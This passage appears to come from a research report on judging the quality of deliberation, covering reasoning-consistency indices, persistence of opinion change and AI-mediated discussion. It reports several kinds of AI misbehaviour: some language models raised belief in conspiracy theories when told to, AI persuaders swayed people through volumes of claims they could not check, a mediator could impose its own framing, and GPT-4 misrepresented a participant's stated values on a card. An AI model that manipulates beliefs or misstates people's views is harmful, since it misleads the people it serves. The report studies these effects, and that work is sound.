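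That was the largest rise among the 19 forums, all in Western countries. The index rose in 16 of them and fell in three. The average change was about 0.14, or 0.12 without the Bloomfield jury. Niemeyer and colleagues' statistical model estimates the effect of taking part at 0.113.

| Group | People analysed | DRI before | DRI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track jury | 12 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
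| Uppsala, with group building and mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, with a briefing on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, surveys only | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 17 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing, surveys only | 19 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 52 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The two groups that only answered the surveys did not improve, which supports the view that deliberation caused the rises. But the Uppsala control group's score fell by 0.12, though its members only filled in the same survey twice. Niemeyer and Veri say this fall was not statistically significant. It is about as large as the average gain from deliberation, however, so a rise of 0.1 in a single group of 20 is weak evidence of improvement.

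Group building, meaning activities at the start that prepare people to deliberate together, helped more than any other design feature. Niemeyer and colleagues rate it from 1 (little or no introduction) to 5. At level 4, participants work out their own rules for the discussion, and level 5 adds cognitive training such as mindfulness. The 11 forums at levels 4 and 5 gained about 0.20 on average, compared with about 0.06 for the eight at lower levels. Group building appeared to help most with complex issues. Longer forums did no better, and forums with a direct influence on policy may have done worse when the issue was complex, perhaps because people began to act strategically.

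Most of this evidence comes from comparing forums that also differed in topic, country and survey. The Uppsala study is a better test because its groups considered the same issue, begging, and answered the same survey. In that study, group building raised the index by 0.24 and the briefing by 0.19. The difference is small, and the mindfulness training could account for some of it.

### Conformity and small groups

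A higher DRI might only mean that people gave in to the majority. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that conformity should lower the index, because people would agree more on the options without agreeing more on the considerations. This is true of the unanimous group with unrelated reasons, but not in general. If Ben copied enough of Ana's ranking to raise their agreement on the options from 0.2 to 0.6, their distance from the line would drop to zero without either of them reasoning about anything. Many of the forums also began with more agreement on considerations than on options, so conformity could have raised their scores.

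Niemeyer and colleagues have two better replies. First, participants filled in the surveys privately, so they had nothing to gain by pretending to agree. Second, in forums such as Uppsala's, pairs who still disagreed about both the considerations and the options also moved closer to the line, which giving in to the majority can't explain. Researchers who use the index should therefore report the change for these pairs separately.

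In a small group, one careless member can also lower the DRI sharply. In a group of five, each person belongs to four of the ten pairs. Suppose one member's careless answers create gaps of 0.8 with everyone else, while all the other gaps are 0.2. The DRI is then 0.12 instead of 0.60. In a group of 50, the same careless member would reduce it only to about 0.55. An AI mediator that works with groups of five would therefore have to be tested on many groups before its average DRI was reliable.

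People who leave can also change the score. In an Australian forum on climate change, some committed sceptics walked out when they realised their views would not prevail, and Niemeyer and colleagues report that deliberative reason improved after they had gone. Researchers should compare the same people before and after, or the departure of a few outliers could look like better reasoning. They also need to know who didn't answer, since the analysis covers 387 of the 722 people who deliberated across the 19 forums.

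*deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) provides free software that calculates the DRI and tests whether the links between considerations and preferences could be due to chance. The software shuffles the data, 10,000 times by default, and counts how often the shuffled version scores at least as high as the real one. This test is particularly useful for like-minded groups. If everyone gives nearly the same answers to everything, both correlations are high for every pair and so is the DRI, but swapping two members' rankings would hardly change it. The software uses an "adjusted" formula unless the user chooses the original, so studies should report which they used.

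### Good discussions that leave reasons unconnected

*The Deliberative Deficit* argues that a group can talk well, by measures such as the DQI, without reasoning together. Its evidence comes from the language-model discussions whose automated AQuA scores nearly matched those of human discussions. Groups of five models discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and completed the DRI survey before and after.

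When the models had instructions describing the norms of good deliberation, their DRI rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the human assemblies on the same topics. The 95% confidence interval for their gain over models that only answered the surveys is −0.004 to 0.076, so the true gain could be zero. The models did best on a question about replacing a bridge, and their scores fell on contested topics such as begging and Swiss healthcare reform. In the transcripts, they acknowledged one another and gave many reasons but rarely defended incompatible positions.

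One explanation is that the models had little to reconcile, since their initial survey answers were only about a third as far apart as the human participants'. In a pilot, the models played characters based on real participants' answers, which made them more diverse than the humans, but their DRI still didn't rise. The pilot had only 60 discussions on three topics, too few to rule out a small improvement.

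These results show that a discussion can produce a polite, well-argued transcript without any reliable gain in how well reasons and positions fit together. They don't show how often this happens among people, who usually begin with real disagreements. *The Deliberative Deficit* cites earlier studies in which good procedure and good outcomes did not go together in human groups either. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest using the DRI and DQI together to test whether they are correlated, but leave this for future research. Li and colleagues found that an AI reflection partner slightly raised discourse quality, but until someone tests that correlation, we can't tell from this finding whether the partner also helped people connect their reasons to their positions.

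### Choosing the statements

The result depends heavily on which statements the survey includes. Niemeyer and Veri warn that very general statements can produce a high score before anyone has deliberated. Almost everyone can agree that "young people matter", for instance, without addressing the real dispute. Leaving out an important consideration can make the score too low. If the survey has no statement about adult responsibilities, Ewan may seem to share Ana's reasons but inexplicably reject her conclusion.

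Including the statement doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose Ana and Ewan each rank 30 considerations. They put 29 in the same order, but Ewan ranks "the vote should come with full adult responsibilities" first and Ana ranks it last. Their rankings still have a correlation of 0.81. If this one disagreement leads them to rank the options in opposite orders, the gap is 1.81, and the index scores them as highly inconsistent. Yet both may have reasoned well, because one consideration can outweigh all the others.

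Niemeyer and colleagues would probably object that someone who bases a decision on a single point has failed to integrate the rest. The objection would be fair if Ewan had ignored the other 29 considerations, but he might have thought about each of them and found them less important. Researchers could ask people how much each consideration influenced their ranking, as well as how far they agree with it, though this would lengthen an already long survey.

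Writing the statements is also slow, since researchers usually interview people and read a lot of media coverage. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Lucerne, describes a method that uses AI to do much of this work. Software converts news articles into embeddings and sorts them by topic by comparing them with sample statements. A language model then drafts considerations and policy options from the most relevant articles, and people make the final selection. Flechtner used the method for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs. To check it, he also applied it to food policy and compared the results with a survey that people had written for an earlier assembly.

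This method can take in far more material than a few researchers could read, so it may find arguments they would have missed. But news articles overrepresent the people journalists quote. They might never include a 16-year-old carer's reason for wanting the vote, which an interviewer could have heard in an afternoon. Researchers could test the method by giving the same participants an automatically generated survey and a human-written one, and comparing how much the DRI changes on each. If the DRI rose sharply on one and not at all on the other, the choice of statements would be driving the result.

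### Coherence around a mistake

A group can be consistent and wrong. If all five members believe Ben's claim that early voting forms a lasting habit, and all favour votes at 16 because of it, their DRI will be equally high whether or not the claim is true. This follows from the measure's design, since Niemeyer and colleagues deliberately avoid judging the content of a group's conclusions.

They do think that deliberation makes shared errors less likely, because a false belief has to fit with everything else the group considers relevant. The Bloomfield jury is encouraging, since misleading claims lost much of their influence there. Niemeyer and Veri also used the same survey to compare 43 self-identified climate sceptics with 59 non-sceptics before they deliberated. The sceptics scored 0.39 and the non-sceptics 0.59, so in this case the people with less accurate beliefs were also less consistent.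 But 0.39 still indicates a fair amount of consistency, and the index doesn't measure whether anyone supplied the facts that would correct a group's mistake.

### Coherence that comes from the AI

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published DRI scores for a human deliberation mediated or facilitated by AI. *The Deliberative Deficit* suggests that this kind of evaluation could show whether people who used the Habermas Machine had integrated one another's perspectives or merely accepted a statement that suited everyone. The original data aren't enough to tell, because participants wrote opinions in their own words and rated a single position. They would have needed to rate a common list of considerations and rank several options, both before and after deliberating. With 30 statements to sort each time, the surveys could easily take longer than the machine's 15 minutes per question.

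Even if such a study found a large rise, the consistency might have come from the AI. Suppose a mediator tells the group, "Those who think political interest matters will want to wait, and those who care about fairness will want votes at 16." Everyone might adopt this way of connecting reasons to options. The DRI would then rise, and Carla's idea that low interest is a reason to lower the age would disappear without anyone arguing against it.

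Niemeyer and colleagues discuss the same worry about human experts. They argue that a single framing is unlikely to dominate when participants hear from advocates on different sides, and they found no sign of it in their own results. They also see nothing wrong with people accepting an expert's framework after thinking about it. This last point applies equally to AI, but the point about opposing advocates is weaker, because everyone in a Habermas Machine group reads the same text from the same AI system.

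Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning each group to one of two AI mediators. One would present low political interest as a reason to wait, and the other as a reason to combine the first vote with lessons at school. If the DRI rose equally in both conditions, but participants connected political interest to whichever policy their mediator had suggested, the connection would have come from the AI. The survey should also include considerations that neither mediator mentions. If participants' views on these also came to match their rankings more closely, that would be better evidence that they had done some of the reasoning themselves.

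## Opinion change and whether it lasts

The DRI compares surveys from before and after a deliberation, and the same surveys show how much people's opinions changed. These changes are easy to misread. The average opinion can stay the same even if everyone changes their mind, and a large shift may have little to do with the AI or disappear within months.

### Four kinds of change

Net change is the difference between a group's average rating before and after deliberation. Gross individual change is the average distance people moved in either direction. Convergence is a fall in the spread of ratings or, as Li and colleagues measured it, in the distance between the two most extreme members. Shift toward the majority is the average movement toward whichever side had more supporters at the start.

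Imagine that the group of five had a different conversation about votes at 16:

| Member | Before | After | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | She takes Dev's worry about political interest more seriously |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | He learns that the research on voting habits has a correction |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | She likes the idea of combining the first vote with lessons at school |
| Dev | 3 | 4 | He realises he wouldn't take the vote from uninterested adults |
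| Ewan | 2 | 3 | He learns that adult responsibilities begin at different ages |

The average rating is 4.2 both times, which hides how much individual opinions changed during the hour. All five people moved, by 1.2 points on average, as much as in the original session that ended in unanimity. The spread of ratings fell from 1.47 to 1.17, so opinions converged somewhat. The group also went from 3–2 in favour to an even split with one person neutral.

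In a single group, net change and shift toward the majority are the same size, but they can differ when researchers average across groups. If one group starts 3–2 in favour and moves up by half a point, and another starts 3–2 against and moves down by half a point, the average net change is zero but the average shift toward the majority is half a point. Conformity could produce this pattern, and the average net change would not reveal it.

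Gross change also needs a baseline, because people rarely give identical answers twice. In the reflection stage of Li and colleagues' experiment, chatbot users' answers moved by 0.42 points, while those of people who watched an unrelated video moved by 0.24. Only about 0.18 points of the chatbot users' change therefore exceeds what repeating the survey and watching an unrelated video would produce.

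### Which comparison isolates the AI

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes online dialogues in which participants were asked, before and after, whether the public has useful insights for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share who said yes rose in every dialogue, which the researchers called basic evidence that deliberation had changed people's views. But comparing the two surveys can't show whether deliberation caused the rise or whether participants were readier to call the public's views on AI useful simply because they had just spent a session giving their own.

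Comparison groups can show which part of the deliberation process changed people's opinions, if each group adds only one part. The figures below are hypothetical increases in support for lowering the voting age to 16, measured on a seven-point scale.

| Condition | What participants do | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | Answer the questions twice | 0.1 |
| Information only | Also read a balanced briefing | 0.3 |
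| Others' opinions | Also read what their group members wrote | 0.4 |
| Human facilitation | Also discuss the question, with a person in charge | 0.8 |
| AI facilitation | Have the same discussion, with an AI in charge | 0.9 |

An organiser who compared AI facilitation with the surveys alone would report an effect of 0.8 points, which is the right figure for deciding whether to hold the event. Compared with a human facilitator, the AI adds 0.1 points, and most published comparisons can't separate that contribution from the rest of the effect. The Finnish trial came close to separating it by randomising people between human moderators and the Stanford platform, and opinions shifted similarly in both groups.

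The information-only condition matters because an AI often supplies facts as well as running a conversation. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) included such a condition in two experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They randomly assigned each person to talk to a language model that argued against the theory, read a fixed list of the known facts, or chat with the model about something else.

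On a scale from 0 to 100, the debate with the AI reduced belief in the theory by 7.0 points (Trump) and 7.5 points (Kirk) more than the unrelated chat did. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the list alone accounts for only about 1.4 and 1.0 points. This doesn't prove that conversation caused the additional reduction, because the AI could also choose facts that answered each person's particular theory. Comparing the debate with a written list tailored to each person would separate the effect of conversation from the effect of tailoring.

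### How 500 people can count as 278

If Carla makes a good argument, all four of her companions may move, and researchers who count this as four independent changes will be too confident in their result. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a group are compared with people from different groups. It is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. For groups of *m* people, researchers divide the sample size by the design effect:

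design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. A study of 500 people carries as much information as one of about 278 independent people (500 ÷ 1.8).

This can change whether a result is statistically significant. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average change among 500 independent people has a margin of error of 0.13 points. Among 278, the margin is 0.18. An average rise of 0.15 would therefore pass the usual significance test if the analysis wrongly assumed 500 independent people, but fail if it correctly used 278.

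Larger groups make the problem worse. With the same correlation and groups of 13, about the size used in one of the best-known Deliberative Polls, 500 people would count as only 147 independent participants. Recruiting more groups helps much more than enlarging existing ones.

### Calculating persistence

Persistence is the share of an opinion shift that remains at a later follow-up:

persistence = (follow-up − before) ÷ (after − before)

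If a group's average rating is 4.0 before deliberation, 4.8 just after and 4.4 six months later, persistence is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 50%. A result of 0% means the average has returned to its starting point, and a negative result means it has moved past that point in the other direction. A result above 100% means the average kept moving in the same direction after deliberation.

This calculation also needs to account for change in the comparison group. If people who only answered the surveys averaged 4.0, 4.0 and 4.2, then half of the change that seemed to remain would have happened without deliberation. The effect of deliberation would be 0.8 points at first and 0.2 at the follow-up, a persistence of 25%.

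A persistence of 50% might mean that everyone lost half of their shift, or that half of the people kept all of theirs and the rest lost all of it. The formula also fails when the initial shift is tiny. If a group's average is 4.0 before deliberation, 4.1 right after and 4.2 at follow-up, persistence is 200%, though both changes could be noise. For the group whose average stayed at 4.2, the formula would require dividing by zero.

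As an alternative, Costello and colleagues compared individuals who began with the same belief, checking whether those who changed more on the day still differed from the others at the follow-up. This uses the changes in every condition, so it can detect persistence that a comparison of averages would miss. But something else might have affected both the second answer and the follow-up answer, and the researchers call the results merely suggestive.

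### Dropout, noisy answers and later events

Dropout can distort estimates of persistence, just as it can distort estimates of dissenters' endorsement. Suppose 100 people all shift by the same amount, and six months later 60 have kept the shift and 40 have lost it. True persistence is 60%. If only 20 of the 40 who lost the shift respond to the follow-up, along with all 60 who kept it, the researchers will calculate 75% (60 of 80).

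Dropout can also differ between conditions. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a study of common misconceptions, 11.2% of the people who had discussed their misconceptions with an AI were missing after two months, compared with 20.0% of those who had a neutral conversation with an AI and 8.0% of those who read a textbook. The people who left had held their misconceptions about as strongly at the start as those who stayed, which is reassuring, but their beliefs may still have changed by a different amount.

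Researchers can partly correct for dropout by giving more weight to returning participants who resemble those who did not return. If only half of the young men come back, each one who does counts twice. This corrects for characteristics the researchers recorded, such as age and initial opinion, but not for unrecorded reasons for staying away, such as embarrassment at having changed one's mind again. Researchers should therefore also calculate how much of the opinion change lasted under the worst and best assumptions about those who did not return.

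Noisy answers create a different error, especially in studies of people with extreme views. Suppose researchers select people who rate votes at 16 very low, with an average of 2.0. The group's usual average is 2.5, but some people were in a bad mood or misread the question. Deliberation raises the average to 3.0, and six months later it is back at 2.5. The formula gives 50%, although none of the change from deliberation remains. A comparison group selected in the same way that did not deliberate would average 2.0, 2.5 and 2.5 in the same three surveys, which shows that the rise from 2.0 to 2.5 happens without deliberation.

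Comparison groups also control for later events, provided these affect everyone equally. If a popular politician endorses votes at 16 between the surveys, support should rise in both groups. But people who have spent a weekend deliberating on the subject may follow the news about it more closely and react more strongly. Researchers then have to decide whether to count that stronger reaction as part of the effect of deliberation or remove it from the estimate.

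### America in One Room

Deliberative Polling has produced the most detailed evidence on whether opinion changes last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports on one such event, America in One Room, and its follow-up surveys. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They met in groups with human moderators and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 844 people only answered the surveys.

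Of the 47 proposals discussed, 26 sharply divided Republicans and Democrats at the start. On 20 of those, the parties' average positions moved significantly closer over the weekend. Bzdek reports some large changes in *Can deliberation save democracy?*. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Positive feelings towards the other party also rose by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, according to *America in One Room*, a page by NORC, the research organisation that recruited the sample.

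Ten months later, most of the change in policy opinions had disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column shows the result of applying the persistence formula to their averages.

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
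| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | −62% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| All 26 questions | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

People moved right on the economy and left on everything else, so larger movements partly cancelled out in the overall shift of 0.27 points. On health care, 92% of the shift lasted, but the original shift was only a quarter of a point. The environment figure is negative because people first moved left by just 0.13 points, then ended up slightly more conservative than they had started.

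Even the overall 33% is probably too high. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the deliberators with the control group over the same ten months, the lasting effect on policy views appeared to disappear. Dropout is unlikely to explain this, because 491 of the 523 deliberators answered the later survey. Those months did include the start of the pandemic and a bitter presidential campaign.

A year after the event, the deliberators' policy positions had drifted back, but their voting intentions still differed from the control group's. Fishkin and colleagues report that Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among the deliberators and by 3.8 among the controls. They argue that the weekend made people more politically engaged, and that this affected their votes. The gap between the groups is weaker evidence than a difference in how they changed, because people willing to spend a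 weekend in Dallas may already have differed from the controls. But a study that measured only policy positions would have missed any lasting effect on voting.

### Follow-ups from the automated platform

Fishkin's team has since run similar events on the Stanford video platform, where software manages the discussion. In 2021, 962 Americans met there in 104 small groups to discuss climate and energy, and 661 others only answered the surveys. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear power plants.

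*Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?*, an article by the organisers in Persuasion, reports that participants also answered more knowledge questions correctly, with the average share rising from 62% to 78%. This is better evidence of improvement than a shift in opinion, because the questions have right answers. But participants' judgment about what to do may still be poor, since a person can learn more about emissions without getting better at weighing them against jobs.

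The team surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. Among people who called climate the most important issue, deliberators were 10 percentage points more likely than controls to want a Democratic Congress. For crime, which nobody had discussed at the event, the link between the issue and the vote was the same in both groups. The organisers conclude that deliberation made people more likely to vote according to their views on the subject they discussed.

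That is plausible, and the comparison with crime makes it more plausible. But people weren't randomly assigned to think climate important a year later. If deliberation changed who gave that answer, the deliberators and controls who gave it may have differed in other ways. The analysis of the later survey also focuses on voting, so it doesn't show how many of the 66 shifts in policy opinion lasted.

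Another event does offer such figures. In June 2023, more than 500 people used the platform to discuss how American elections should work, and the organisers surveyed them again about three months later. These are some of the results from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, a summary of the follow-up, with persistence calculated from its percentages:

| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later | Persistence |
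|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% | 90% |

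These shifts lasted much better than those from Dallas, but the follow-up came after three months rather than ten. The summary also includes only policy changes that still differed significantly from the control group's at the follow-up, so any shift that had faded completely would be missing. The average persistence across every question at the event could be much lower.

People's confidence in their own opinions hardly faded. That may be welcome in citizens who had thought politics was not for them, but less so in people who have become surer of a mistake. The survey item does not distinguish between these cases.

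### What nobody has followed up

These follow-ups cover an AI facilitator that manages turns and time. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a follow-up of people who used the Habermas Machine or another AI mediator that writes consensus statements, so we don't know how long the Habermas Machine's eight-point rise in group agreement lasts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 essay that research on how AI mediation affects participants' engagement is still limited.

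The follow-ups from the Stanford platform also lack a group with human moderators, so they can't show whether automated moderation makes opinion changes more or less durable. Comparing the 2019 and 2023 results can't show this either, because the events had different topics and follow-up intervals.

A proper test would need a large sample. Suppose AI mediation and human mediation both raise support by 0.8 points, and after six months the AI groups have kept 50% of the rise and the human groups 25%. The difference at the follow-up is then 0.2 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting it 80% of the time takes about 880 independent people in each condition. If people deliberate in groups of five and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.2, that rises to about 1,590. If three in ten people also drop out, each condition has to start with about 2,270 people, or more than 450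 groups. Adjusting for people's initial ratings would reduce these numbers somewhat. Running 450 groups is cheap with an AI mediator but expensive with human mediators.

### AI can change minds in either direction

A change in opinion is not an improvement just because it lasts. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Nieman Lab reported that 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by 20% on average. About 100% of that effect remained two months later.

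Weaker belief in these conspiracy theories is an improvement because most of them are false. The fact that the change lasted shows that people weren't just being polite to the chatbot, but we judge the new belief to be better because of the evidence about the moon landing or the pandemic. There is no equivalent evidence to settle whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote.

Conversation with an AI can also make beliefs worse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The sizes of the two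 effects were not significantly different. Participants rated the arguments of the AI that promoted the theories more highly and said they had learned more from it.

GPT-4o with its normal safeguards had much the same effects. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Some of that rise came from the AI arranging true statements misleadingly. Of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

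Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers, for ethical reasons, corrected them immediately. After the correction, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. But if an AI mediator slants a discussion about values, participants may never receive a correction, and no fact-checker could write one that both sides would accept.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how far AI systems and people could shift UK participants' opinions on policy questions by text. The AI moved opinions 8.2 percentage points further than members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers limited the AI to replies as short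 and slow as the debaters', its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

The likely reason is the number of claims the AI made. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when claims were false.

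In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers calculate that the AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. Return rates were similar in both conditions, and the AI's advantage remained after several adjustments for dropout.

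If persistence measured the quality of a judgment, the AI's persuasion would rate above the debaters', because more of its effect lasted. The comparison with Dallas is also awkward for supporters of deliberation. A conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI instructed to argue one side had a detectable effect on policy opinions five to ten months later, whereas a weekend of balanced discussion left no lasting effect distinguishable from the control group. The two studies used different questions and samples, so they don't establish that persuasion lasts longer than deliberation, but the AI result shows that opinion change can last even when the process is one-sided.

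An AI mediator or facilitator is not usually told to persuade anyone. But the same models can play either role, and a facilitator that answers questions with many facts is acting much like the persuaders that succeeded. If AI-run groups change their opinions more than human-run ones, researchers should count the claims the AI made and check whether they favoured one side.

### Should a considered judgment be stable?

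We might expect a well-considered opinion to be stable. If Dev circled 5 because he was tired of being outnumbered, he will probably be back at 3 within a week, and a follow-up would show this. Someone who has thought a question through should also be less easily swayed by how a pollster phrases it.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion doesn't undermine a Deliberative Poll. Its purpose is to find out what people think when they have heard both sides and the arguments are fresh in their minds. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. A council that wants advice on the voting age can use the view people reached at the end of the weekend, much as a court doesn't ask jurors to confirm their verdict a year later. This is a good defence of the poll as a source of advice but, as Fishkin and colleagues recognise, it gives less support to the hope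 that deliberation makes people better at judging for themselves.

Their argument also depends on why people reverted. Ewan may have forgotten the point about responsibilities beginning at different ages. Researchers could test this by reminding a random half of the participants of the arguments just before the follow-up survey. If the reminded half returned to the positions they held just after deliberating, the others had probably forgotten the reasons rather than rejected them.

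Sometimes a judgment should change. If Ben supports votes at 16 because of the claim about habit, and reads about the corrected research a month later, he should become less confident. His persistence score would then fall because his judgment had improved, whereas he would score 100% if he ignored the correction.

A better test than persistence alone would vary what people encounter at the follow-up. Some would see the original question in different words, and others would see a relevant new fact. Here are hypothetical changes in the ratings of three groups who had all relied on the claim about habit:

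| | Different wording | News of the corrected research |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Group B | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Group C | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Group B's opinions would persist the most in ordinary life, because nothing changes its members' minds. Group C's members respond to the correction, but they respond just as much to a change of phrasing, so their changes of opinion are not a sign of careful thought. Only Group A's members change their opinions when something relevant changes and keep them otherwise.

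The test works here because everyone can agree that the correction bears on a view based on the habit claim. Purely evaluative reasons are harder to classify. Ewan might soften his opposition to votes at 16 when his daughter reaches that age and he sees how seriously she takes the news. He could say he now understands something about 16-year-olds that he had missed, while Dev could say Ewan is just fond of his daughter. Researchers could ask Ewan whether he would give the vote to other people's 16-year-olds who take less interest. If he would, he is thinking of more than his daughter, though Dev might still think Ewan's original view was right.

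## Testing whether the new value judgments are better

We can't tell whether Ewan's new opinion is better than his old one from how long it lasts, his fairness rating, or the transcript. A few researchers have tried to measure improvement in the values themselves. They have asked people whether one value is wiser than another, compared an AI's influence with that of a process they already trust, and tested whether irrelevant changes affect a judgment.

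### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a way to collect people's own verdicts on values. They wanted to decide which values a chatbot should follow, but their method could also help to judge a deliberation. It has six steps:

1. Each participant picks a difficult request that someone might send to a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose 10-year-old won't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.
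2. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan, GPT-4 asks about a real choice they have made and what they paid attention to.
3. GPT-4 writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. If an earlier participant's card means the same thing, the new participant sees that card instead and says how well it fits.
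4. GPT-4 finds pairs of related values and writes a story about someone who moved from one value to the other.
5. Each participant reads three of these stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. The options are yes, no and not sure.
6. If a majority says yes, the pair becomes an arrow in the moral graph, pointing from the old value to the wiser one. The arrow applies only in a particular context, such as "when motivation is an issue".

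Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if people who learn to choose by it no longer need the old one in that context. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters. It isn't wiser if people have just decided to care about a different good altogether.

One arrow in the parenting case runs from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". In the accompanying story, the narrator believes in strict routines but feels exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily spends hours on research without needing discipline, and concludes that curiosity is a better route to achievement. Participants agreed that this change was a gain in wisdom. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because the two serve different goods.

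Klingefjord and colleagues identified the leading values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages by their links. Under this method, a value gains more from beating a value that has beaten others. In the abortion case, "Informed Autonomy" was the value that came up most often in 60 interviews with people who had had or considered an abortion. It rose to the top of the PageRank ranking as more participants voted, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, though the result covers only one value on one question.

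### What 500 Americans thought of it

The trial's 500 participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation, and typically finished in 15 minutes. The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value was judged wiser than the one before. *OpenAI x DFT* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023), an earlier account of the trial, reports many cases where Republicans and Democrats had voted for different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either.

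Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and 89% thought the graph was fair, but they describe the second figure in three ways. In the abstract, it is the share of participants who thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won. In the results section, it is the share who agreed that their value was in a fair position when they saw it beside one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise. In an appendix, it is the share of cases in which people whose value had lost endorsed the winner ahead of their own.

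The appendix version would be by far the best evidence of improvement, because people would be conceding that someone else's value was better than theirs. But answering the question described in the results section doesn't require that concession. Ewan could call his value's position fair because he accepts how the vote went, and still prefer his own value.

The "wiser" votes are also indirect evidence, because participants judged characters in stories, not whether they had become wiser themselves. To test a deliberation, researchers would have to show people the values they expressed before and after it, in their own words, and ask whether the change was an improvement.

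### The AI wrote both the values and the stories

GPT-4 wrote the cards, chose which values to compare and wrote the stories, following instructions to make each transition seem like a plausible gain in wisdom. So participants may have been judging GPT-4's writing as much as the values.

A published interview shows how a card can differ from what a person believes. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder. After several questions about her faith, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that this would mean encouraging people to follow false religions. GPT-4 explained that the card was only about her own values, and she objected again. She finally accepted it "only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value without showing her a corrected card. The card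 left out this condition, which she had stated three times, although Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success at getting from a slogan to the underlying value. A milder value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", then won that part of the graph.

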